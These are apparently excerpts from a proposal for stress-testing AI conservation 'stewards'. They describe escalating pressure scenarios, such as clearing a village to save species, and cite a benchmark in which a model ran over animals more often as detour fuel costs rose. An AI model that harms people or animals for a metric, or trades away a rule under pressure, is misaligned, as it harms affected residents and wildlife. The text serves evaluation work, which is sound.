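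Northen and Wang's test only pressures models to damage nature. Tests should also pressure them to harm people, as a conservation agency with a 30% target could do to an AI steward. The same six levels would work, with hectares protected as the only metric and "ignore the residents' objections" as the fifth level. A model that passed the original test by always protecting the ecosystem might do very badly on this one.

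Testers can check whether a rule works as a constraint by increasing what the system must give up to follow it. In *HarvestBench*, Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when the detour used 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it used 8, so it was trading the animals against fuel. For a steward that is forbidden to evict anyone, testers could propose clearing a village to save one species, then ten, then a hundred. If it refuses the first two plans and accepts the third, it gives the rule a large weight but doesn't treat it as a constraint.

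In some cases, inaction should be the irreversible choice, such as when a disease will kill the last frogs unless someone treats them. Other cases should test whether the steward notices a harm or a burial ground that nobody has mentioned, tells people what it knows before asking them to decide, and stops when someone with the authority tells it to.

Testers need about 300 independent cases to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs in one case out of a hundred, and more to learn which kinds of case cause it. They should run the cases several times on the complete system, with its real prompt and software, and again after every update. An independent body could hold the cases, and local communities could write some of them and check the answers that concern their own land.
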